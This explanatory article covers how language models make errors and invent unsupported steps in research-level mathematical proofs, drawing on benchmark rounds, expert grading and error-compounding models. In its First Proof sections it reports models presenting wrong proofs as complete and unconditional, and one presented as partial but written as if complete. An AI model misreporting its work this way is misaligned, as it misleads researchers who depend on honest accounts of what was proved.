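# Errors and fabricated steps in language models' research-level reasoning

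## What research proofs demand beyond competition problems

Since 2025 the strongest language models have written mathematical proofs good enough for an olympiad gold medal, and during 2026 they settled problems that had been open for decades. They also produce long, fluent derivations that contain false statements, unjustified steps, and citations to papers that do not contain the cited result. These errors do the most damage in research, where there is no known answer to check against. Most of the evidence about them comes from mathematics, because experts who read a proof closely can usually agree on whether it is right.

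### How a model writes a derivation

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, appends it, and repeats. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. This working may include false starts, corrections and trials on small cases. Because each new token depends on the text before it, a correct calculation or a mistake early in the working can affect what the model writes many pages later.

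Nothing in this loop tests whether a sentence is true. Training makes correct continuations more likely, often far more likely, but the model produces a line such as "by the previous lemma, the sequence converges" by the same procedure whether or not the lemma applies.

Users and companies therefore build checks around the model. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Liam Price, a hobbyist, asks a chatbot for a solution, then asks a fresh instance of the chatbot to check it, and continues until he gets something workable. The second instance acts as a *verifier*, a model that judges whether a proof is correct. A *harness* is software that automates such rounds by splitting up the task and calling the model many times.

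### Proofs, lemmas and invented steps

A *proof* is a chain of statements, each of which follows from definitions, established results or earlier statements in the chain. A *lemma* is a smaller result used in a larger proof. Mathematicians reuse lemmas. For example, Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants added their lemmas to the shared library of Lean, a programming language and proof checker, so that later researchers could build on them. A *conjecture* is a statement that somebody has proposed as true but nobody has proved.

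Confirming cases do not prove a conjecture. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

In everyday use, *hallucination* means a false fact, such as a wrong date, that a reader can look up. In a derivation, the invented content is usually a step. Suppose a model writes that n² + n + 41 is "well known" to be prime for every whole number n, and then draws a conclusion from this. The sentence resembles many correct ones in mathematical papers, but it has no proof or source. If the conclusion needs the claim, the claim is *load-bearing*, and a load-bearing claim with neither a proof nor a source that contains it is an *unsupported premise*. This claim is true for n below 40 but false at n = 40, so an argument that uses only the smaller values needs just a small correction, while one that needs every n is left without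 support.

A flawed proof can still reach a true conclusion, and a lemma that a model made up may also be true. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps before it are valid. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI systems on mathematicians' unpublished problems, reports proofs in which a key claim supposedly follows from "standard arguments" that never appear.

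### From olympiad medals to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, sets six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each, for a maximum of 42 points. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six and scored 35. The olympiad's coordinators graded its answers by the same criteria as students' answers, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI did not enter but ran an experimental model on the same problems under the same time limits, without internet access or other tools, and announced the same score. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold.

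In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver standard with 28 points, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. The 2025 model read the official wording and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose within the time limit. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned a perfect 42 points a year later.

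By then the leading models had moved on to research problems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős on how many pairs of points in a finite set in the plane can be the same distance apart, and the mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Howlett's *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* recounts that in July Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing statement in algebra, and that in September mathematicians using Anthropic and OpenAI models solved the first Millennium Prize Problem in 20 years. That problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI wrote its solution out in full in Lean, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced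 math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts full solutions to 63% of them and special cases of another 27%. Roman Sauer, who recognised one of his own techniques in two of the solutions, called them "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day. The errors described here come from models this capable and from their immediate predecessors.

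### What changes when the problem comes from research

Here, a *research-level problem* is a question that arose in a mathematician's own work and whose answer was not public when the model attempted it. It differs from a competition problem in several ways that affect model errors.

Research proofs differ most obviously from competition solutions in length. An olympiad solution has to be short enough for a student to write by hand in an afternoon. First Proof asked its contributors for problems with human proofs of at most eight pages, which is short for a research argument. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read. Each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, so the *per-step error rate*, the chance that a step is wrong when the steps before it are right,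 matters more as proofs get longer.

Many competition problems have a numerical answer, which a marker can compare with the key in seconds (*final-answer grading*). Olympiad contestants must write a rigorous argument, but their graders have model solutions to consult. A research theorem of the form "every object of this kind has this property" has no number to compare, so a reviewer has to check the argument itself. Counterexamples are a partial exception, because some are easy to check. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture fits in a tweet, and routine algebra confirms it. But the counterexample to Erdős's distance conjecture is a construction from algebraic number theory that Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called "intimidating", and OpenAI published it with a companion paper in which nine mathematicians assessed it. Most results are not counterexamples. Leech and colleagues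 count 78 among the 372 in the October release.

Olympiad contestants also know that a solution exists and that a good student can find it in the time allowed. Researchers may spend months trying to prove something false; most mathematicians had believed the distance conjecture, for example. A problem's status also affects models. Price and his friend Kevin Barreto found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem's answer was unknown, so they learned to prompt it as though the problem were easier. This helps in getting a proof, but it removes a warning that the attempt may fail, which doesn't help in getting an honest report.

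Olympiad problems draw on a small set of theorems that every serious contestant has learned, while a research proof may rest on results scattered across decades of papers, each with its own conditions. Even finding out whether a problem is open can be hard. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted what he believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution of an unsolved Erdős problem. Within hours, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had solved it himself. When a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 conjectures from Bloom's list, it solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

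The language of research is also less settled. Olympiad committees revise a problem's wording until every contestant reads it the same way. Erdős sometimes stated his problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Researchers also coin terms or give a familiar word a special meaning within a single paper. A model that learned the word's usual meaning can then reason correctly about the wrong object.

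The supply of similar examples may matter most. Decades of olympiads have left many problems with published solutions. Luong and Lockhart say that Google DeepMind trained its 2025 model further on theorem-proving data and gave it a curated collection of solutions, along with general hints on approaching olympiad problems. An unpublished research problem has fewer solved problems like it. In First Proof, systems tended to do best on problems that resembled published results. 王 (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, reports the view of Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, that the problems no system solved were not necessarily harder, only further from the published literature. If she is right, how hard a problem is for people is a poor guide to how much a reader can trust a model's proof of it.

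### Ability and reliability

Reports of AI mathematics often conflate three questions: whether a system can solve a problem at all, how often the proofs it submits are correct, and whether its stated confidence distinguishes the correct proofs from the incorrect ones. Proving a famous theorem answers the first question but provides almost no evidence about the other two.

An invented example separates them. Three models each receive the same 100 problems and label every proof they submit either "certain" or "fairly sure".

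| Model | Correct proofs | Proofs submitted | Share correct | Correct among "certain" | Correct among "fairly sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 20 | 100 | 20% | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Newer | 60 | 100 | 60% | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Cautious | 20 | 22 | 91% | 19 of 19 | 1 of 3 |

The newer model solves three times as many problems as the older one, and its proofs are right three times as often. But its confidence labels still don't indicate which proofs are correct, since a "certain" proof is no likelier to be correct than a "fairly sure" one. A reader has to check all 100 proofs to find the 60 good ones. The cautious model solves no more problems than the older one, but it spares the reader 78 bad proofs by stating that it has no solution, which is called an *abstention*. A team with plenty of checkers would choose the newer model, while someone who wants to build on a lemma without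 rereading its proof is better off with the cautious one.

An outside check can make the third question unnecessary. Nobody needed to ask how confident Claude was about the Riemann hypothesis, because several independent programs had checked the proof. Most AI-written mathematics is released with less checking. In the October release, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, and when Leech and colleagues wrote four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Those are small numbers for 372 results, and repairs are normal in new mathematics, but experts had had only four days to read hundreds of papers.

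The 372 results also came from about 4,000 problems OpenAI posed to the model. OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of them. For the roughly 3,600 problems without a result, outsiders cannot tell whether the model abstained or wrote confident proofs that failed a later check, and a mathematician giving such a model a new problem would want to know which.

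## How often expert referees find errors

Measuring an error rate requires a fixed list of problems, every answer a system gives to them, and experts who read those answers closely. Announcements that a model has solved a famous problem usually include none of these. First Proof comes closest to meeting all three requirements. The academic mathematicians who run it gave AI systems unpublished problems in February, June and October 2026, and tightened the procedure after the first round.

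### The February trial

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research for *First Proof* on 5 February and kept the answers encrypted until 14 February. Each question had a human proof of at most five pages. Anyone could attempt the problems with any system. The organisers neither enforced rules about human help nor graded the entries, so people had to sort out which proofs were correct through informal online discussion.

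The organisers tested some models themselves. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and a Gemini model produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. The contributor of the tenth problem gives the same count in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. Even this count slightly overstates the result, because a nearly identical proof of the ninth problem turned out to exist already. An archived copy of Martin Hairer's website also contained a sketch of a proof for the first problem, but the models still failed to fill in the gaps.

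OpenAI entered an unreleased model and published ten attempts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he and his colleagues believed six of them had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI lowered the count to at least five. It had consulted experts during the week and thought its proof of Problem 2 was likely correct, but the official commentary and further analysis by outside mathematicians convinced it that the proof was wrong.

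OpenAI's five are not comparable with the organisers' two. The model was still in training and at first solved only the ninth and tenth problems. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand parts of proofs after expert feedback, and passed text between it and ChatGPT for verification. For some problems they chose the best of a few attempts, and the entries alone do not show how many they discarded. A mathematician who sends one query to a public model gets none of this help or selection.

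### Thirty-nine solutions and thirty referees

For the June round, the organisers ran every system themselves. Contributors supplied the problems, and an independent expert checked each human proof. The contributors also tried their problems on several public models, including versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped one candidate problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model's search found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. None of these models solved any of the ten remaining problems.

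Four systems took part. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt for each problem that included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". The other three were harnesses from universities: ProofCouncil, from a team mostly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus; the UCLA Moonshot Harness; and Princeton's Momus. Each system had 24 hours and no human input after the start, and its solutions could run to 12 pages.

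The editors then replaced the systems' names with those of random animals and gave each solution to two or three specialists from a pool of 30. The referees used four grades. "Essentially flawless" meant that only matters of style were open to dispute, "minor revisions" meant a few errors that an author could readily correct, "major revisions" meant a flaw that needed significant work, and "reject" meant that there was no clear way to salvage the strategy. When some referees asked how to tell minor from major revisions, the editors told them to call a gap minor only if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it and would not need to review the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof had to receive at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations, so whether a solution passed depended only on the mathematics.

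The decisions that Abouzaid and colleagues published add up as follows, with the top two grades counting as a pass.

| System | Main model | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
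| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 22 (56%) failed. Nine of those failures came from Momus, whose team reported that timeouts or a similar fault had corrupted at least four of its calls to the model. Excluding Momus, 13 of 29 solutions (45%) failed.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. On two more, in matroid theory and von Neumann algebras, the best grade was "major revisions". No system solved Problem 4, in metric geometry. Problem 3 asked for which probabilities a certain inequality holds, and ProofCouncil's passing solution settled only some of the cases. The human solution was also partial, and the referees judged ProofCouncil's mathematics correct and new.

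The harnesses' extra computation helped less than its cost might suggest. UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much as a single prompt to its base model and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil did better and was the only system to pass Problems 3 and 5. All three referees rated its proof of Problem 5, on a random differential equation, essentially flawless. The proof differed from the human one and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

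Some failed proofs are also harder to recognize than others. At least four of the 19 rejected solutions stated openly that they did not prove the full result. A fifth was introduced as a partial solution but then written largely as though it were complete. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented its answer to Problem 5 as a complete and unconditional proof, and the editors noted that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

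Published scores for this round disagree, mainly because of Problem 6. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for that problem because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until its time limit ran out. Its total is therefore six. Nature also gave six, while Scientific American gave six or seven. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have earned the top grade on Problem 6, because its base model did and because ProofCouncil had done at least as well as that model on every other problem. In October, First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model had each solved two more problems than in the previous round, reaching nine and seven. That implies seven and five for June, so the announcement appears to credit ProofCouncil with the missing solution. The report's headline figure is also seven, but it counts the problems solved by at least one of the four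 systems.

Grading took experts a lot of work. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the round was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Even correct proofs were hard to check. One referee found a solution to Problem 6 essentially flawless, but warned that its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that it was difficult to check them line by line.

### The October round and the choice not to answer

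In the first two rounds, systems lost no points for a wrong proof. In October, the referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a problem with no submission scored zero. Suppose, to simplify, that a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1. If a proof has probability p of being correct, submitting it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. This is above zero only if p is above one half, so a system that can judge its own work should hold back proofs that are more likely to be wrong than right.

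The organisers raised the page limit for human proofs from eight to 12. They tested five systems between 2 and 5 October, again with 24 hours and no human input. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon on 8 and 9 October to grade anonymous solutions. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the systems and their base models. The scores below come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). According to that paper, a solution counted as correct if it scored 0.5 or better.

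| System | Main model | Submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 |

Siege, a harness from Anthropic, was the only system to withhold answers, which left the referees with 45 solutions to grade. They found 23 correct, or 51%. Every solution from Humanize, a harness built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 (which anyone can download and run), contained major errors. The referees judged Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Of the 35 solutions from the other systems, 23 were correct, or 66%.

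Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, including the five for which Siege withheld an answer, so Siege withheld those answers because of its own limits and not because the problems were defective. It is unclear whether this made the answers it did submit more trustworthy. Three of its five submissions were correct, compared with seven of ten for GPT-6 Astra, which submitted an answer to every problem, but five answers are too few for a comparison. The headline ranking is based on the number of correct solutions, so a withheld proof and a wrong one score the same.

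ProofCouncil got two more problems right than GPT-6 Astra but cost 52 times as much. Its ten answers cost $1,888 in total, and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. Both systems cost less than in June. Humanize cost about $2,000. A harness does not always help, since MerLean called GPT-6 Astra and got four problems right, while GPT-6 Astra without a harness got seven.

In this round, the referees scored exposition and attribution separately from correctness, so a proof could count as correct and still be hard to read or lack adequate citations. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

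### Open problems and longer lists

First Proof's problems all had solutions that somebody knew. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, faced a longer and less certain list. It was the system behind the search through 700 of Erdős's problems described earlier, in which Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, used a model to screen the output before human experts evaluated it. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* puts the number of candidate solutions at 212. The team classified 13 problems as addressed. Five of these had seemingly new solutions and eight turned out to have solutions in the literature. (Quanta Magazine's count is four and nine.)

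*From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains why 13 out of 700 should not be read as a success rate. The 13 include both new proofs and old ones that the search located, and the 700 come from a database's "open" labels, which nobody had checked one by one. Dividing 13 by the 212 candidates still mixes new and old proofs, but it is closer to what a user of such a system experiences. The team had to rule out about 15 other candidates for every problem addressed.

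A valid proof can also fail to answer the intended question. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The agent resolved nine statements from seven problems, with proofs in Lean, but only four of the problems were unambiguously settled. In a fifth, "density" had several readings. The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under a second, and a third remains open. For the other two problems, it resolved only some of the parts or only a variant.

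Adamczewski and Bloom also built their test around Lean. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, choosing the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean in a single attempt, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%), and four other models solved none.

This result complements First Proof's but measures something different. Because the checker rejects any proof with a gap, the score contains no false successes, but it also doesn't show how many wrong arguments the models would have written up in ordinary prose. The score may also understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and run out of money while formalising it. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, points to the proof against Erdős's distance conjecture, which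 takes 18 pages in prose but took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it uses a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

The budget also matters. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release earlier that month. The best model had scored 3% under the $300 limit, but a quarter of the list was solved within about three months once attempts without that limit counted.

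*IMProofBench* (2025) asks models for full proofs of 77 research-level problems, which mathematicians wrote and peer-reviewed, and experts grade the proofs. Each problem also comes with smaller questions whose final answers a program can mark. The models can search the web and use mathematical software, as a researcher would. The paper concluded that models could already solve a significant share of the problems, but those models are now several generations old. Pairing proofs with short answers is useful because it lets graders compare the two on the same material. A test with final answers only, such as *Benchmarks in Leipzig* with its 100 research questions from 49 mathematicians, doesn't allow this comparison.

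### How far the rates carry over to other problems

Ten problems is a small sample. A system that solved 70% of such problems in the long run would solve nine or ten out of ten about 15% of the time. The gap between ProofCouncil's nine and GPT-6 Astra's seven could therefore be partly luck. So could the improvement since June, when both the problems and the definition of a pass were different.

Pooling the solutions of several systems helps less than it seems to. Three of the four systems in June relied on the same base model, so their failures were not independent. On Problem 3, both ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and UCLA's harness built their proofs on a comparison lemma and an estimate that were not in the papers they cited. Agreement between two such systems is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

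The choice of problems affects the rates in both directions. The human proofs were all short, and every problem had a solution, so no system could spend its day on a question that current methods cannot settle. Four of the June problems also stated the result and asked only for a proof. This helped, since Momus tried to prove something false on two of the questions that left the answer open. These features make First Proof easier than much of research. On the other hand, several good models had already failed to solve the June problems, so a typical lemma from a working paper may be easier. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and it probably depends on the field.

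The grader also makes a difference. After the June round, Jiang and colleagues, who included several members of the UCLA team, ran a newer harness, Ansatz, on the same ten problems. They recorded a pass on all ten, nine of them full solutions, compared with five passes for the earlier UCLA harness. But a language model judged these proofs, some searches continued past the original attempt, and the team cautions that its outcomes differ from expert validation. The increase from five to ten combines the effects of a better system, longer runs and a different kind of referee, and nobody can separate them without having people grade the proofs.

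The most common evidence about AI mathematics is weaker than any of these tests because it has no list of attempts. In a 2026 lecture quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, Terence Tao said, "Successes are announced and failures are not." He added that announcements often leave out the cost, the extent of human guidance, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. In a physics example from OpenAI's post on its First Proof entries, GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for how gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, scatter off one another. An internal model then proved it, and the human authors verified it. This is good evidence for that formula, but the post doesn't include a count of failed proposals, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate for derivations in physics.

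Even when a company states the number of attempts, the rate depends heavily on which problems it chose. OpenAI's October release amounts to results on about 9% of the problems posed, but Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement from the company had given a rate of 45%. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on conjectures drawn at random from a collection meant to represent mathematics "in the wild", so a developer cannot pick the problems that suit its model. Somebody competent still has to read the proofs.

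## How errors accumulate over a long argument

A ten-page proof may contain hundreds of inferences, and a single wrong one can invalidate it. So although First Proof's referees failed about half of the October solutions, the systems may have gotten a much smaller share of their inferences wrong.

### The basic formula

Suppose that a conclusion needs n steps and that the per-step error rate is e. One step is correct with probability 1 − e, two steps with probability (1 − e)², and the whole argument with probability

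(1 − e)^n.

If each step independently has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, a 200-step argument has a 0.995^200, or about 37%, chance of containing no errors. A model that gets 199 out of 200 steps right on average would therefore write a flawed proof of that length nearly two times out of three.

If the model or its user catches and repairs 90% of the errors, 0.05% of the steps stay wrong, and the chance of a flawless 200-step argument rises to 0.9995^200, or about 90%. A tenfold drop in the model's own error rate would have the same effect.

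The probability of success, (1 − e)^n, falls to one half at a length of n = ln ½ / ln(1 − e), which is about 0.69/e when the error rate e is small. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles this length.

| Error rate per step | Steps at which success falls to one half | Chance of a flawless 200-step argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 13% |
| 0.5% | 138 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 82% |
| 0.05% | 1,386 | 90% |

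*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of the tasks a model can finish.

### LeCun's argument against language models

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the formula to argue that language models cannot be reliable over long outputs. One of his slides for a March 2023 debate at New York University was headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (*Autoregressive* means writing token by token.) LeCun took e to be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, so the chance of a correct answer shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. The slide, as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, includes the condition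 "assuming independence of errors". According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun himself called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

Applied to tokens, the formula predicts that at an error rate of 0.1%, a proof of 10,000 tokens would be correct about once in 20,000 attempts. GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten proofs right in October. If those proofs were about 10,000 tokens long, this corresponds to one fatal error in every 28,000 tokens. So either the model very rarely makes errors or most of its errors don't invalidate the proof.

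Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is ever corrected.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the steps influence one another, because e is the chance of an error at a step when everything before it is right. But if e is an average rate, the formula underestimates success when errors cluster in some proofs, since more of the others are then free of errors. If a model makes no errors on half of its problems and errs on 1% of steps on the other half, its average rate is 0.5%, for which the formula predicts 37% success over 200 steps. The model would actually succeed every time on the first half and 13% of the time on the second, or 57% overall.

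*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) measured a gap of this kind on software tasks that chain together up to 20 parts. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the parts when it did them separately. If errors were independent, it would pass about 35% of the full chains, but it passed 72.7%. The grading accounts for some of the difference, since a chain can pass without repeating every intermediate check. The paper attributes the rest to real competence. It also found that failures concentrate on parts that interact badly with what earlier parts left behind.

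The assumption that errors are permanent is the weakest of the three for reasoning models. A commenter under the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model can write a wrong answer in its working and later correct it. Miranda suggests treating an argument as either on track or off track. If it goes off track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, the chance that it is on track settles at r/(e + r). With e = 0.5% and r = 5%, this is 91%, however long the argument gets. For a proof, the errors that matter are those left in the final text. If a model never notices its mistakes, r = 0 and LeCun's result holds again.

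Steps also differ in difficulty. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens carry most of the risk, and propose the formula

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where k is the number of key tokens and the other tokens have a much lower error rate. The same formula works for steps. Take a 200-step proof with ten hard steps, each with a 5% chance of error, and 190 routine ones at 0.01%. The chance of success is 59%, almost exactly what the simple formula gives for the average rate. The difference appears when the proof gets longer. Adding 200 more routine steps lowers the chance only to 58%, whereas the simple formula predicts 35%.

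Whether this makes long proofs reliable depends on how fast the number of hard steps, k, grows with length. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that k grows more slowly than length and may level off, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark. In research mathematics, a longer proof often contains more ideas as well as more routine calculation, so the number of hard steps probably keeps growing.

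### Carrying out a known plan

Sinha and colleagues separated the ability to carry out steps from the ability to find them. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out their working, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right over 15 turns. That means an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn, so the rate must have risen after the first turn.

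To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so a long context alone reduces it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. They call this effect *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model's own past mistakes make new ones more likely. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) handled the long context almost perfectly but still showed self-conditioning.

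Reasoning mode removed the effect. Qwen3 models that wrote out their working before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the use of rewards trains such models to complete the task instead of continuing the pattern, and that dropping the old working from the context may also help. However, their measure counts a turn as correct if the model adds the new number properly, even to a wrong total, so it doesn't show whether reasoning corrected the old errors.

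Reasoning models also got much further in a single answer. GPT-5 could complete sums of up to 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 additions. Few steps in a research proof are as easy as adding a two-digit number, so the error rate per step in a proof is probably higher.

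Other experiments also show that mistakes tend to follow earlier mistakes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice science questions after showing them wrong answers. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated a wrong answer already in the context, and seeing an answer made the models more confident even when the answer was wrong.

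Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it doesn't change the chance of a flawless argument. It mainly makes a flawed argument harder to repair, because a reader who fixes the first mistake may find several more after it.

An error in one step can persist through the later steps that build on it. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, running without reasoning, process a ledger and number each entry. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of its past answers so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. In a second set of runs, each later message began with the last correct count, and the model returned to the right number within two steps. The model is small and the task is trivial, but intermediate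 results in a proof work in a similar way, because later steps use them without deriving them again.

### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the best-known and most disputed experiment on long reasoning, in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that can be made longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

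The models' accuracy fell to almost zero on every puzzle once the puzzle was large enough. Near that size, the models also wrote shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The paper concluded that the models do not develop general problem-solving ability.

Critics objected that some of these failures came from the test. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, calculated that a 64,000-token limit leaves room to list the moves for about 12 or 13 disks. The paper also noted that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people if the boat holds only three. Several models could also write a short program that solves the 15-disk tower. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later described the paper, most of which Claude Opus wrote, as a joke full of errors. But Lawrence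 Chan (2025), in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, made the same point about the river crossing and reran the tower puzzle. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the solution was too long to write out, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves anyway.

A later version of the Apple paper dropped the towers of more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. It defended the main result by pointing out that the models start to fail at seven or eight disks, well within their output limits. With eight disks, the models typically make their first wrong move at about move 40 of 255.

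Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time so that output length would not be a problem, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On river crossings that have a solution, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. The smaller puzzle takes far fewer moves but leaves very little choice of valid ones.

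The critics were right about the impossible puzzles, and Chan is right that failing to write out hundreds of moves by hand is different from failing to reason. But the models still made execution errors long before they ran out of space. In research, a model can often avoid this weakness by handing a long calculation to a program, but it cannot do that with most of the inferences in an ordinary proof.

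### Why repetition fails on hard steps

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took a 20-disk tower and completed all of its more than one million moves without a mistake. Their system used a separate model call for each move, supplied only the current position, and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the correct move wins with probability

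1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

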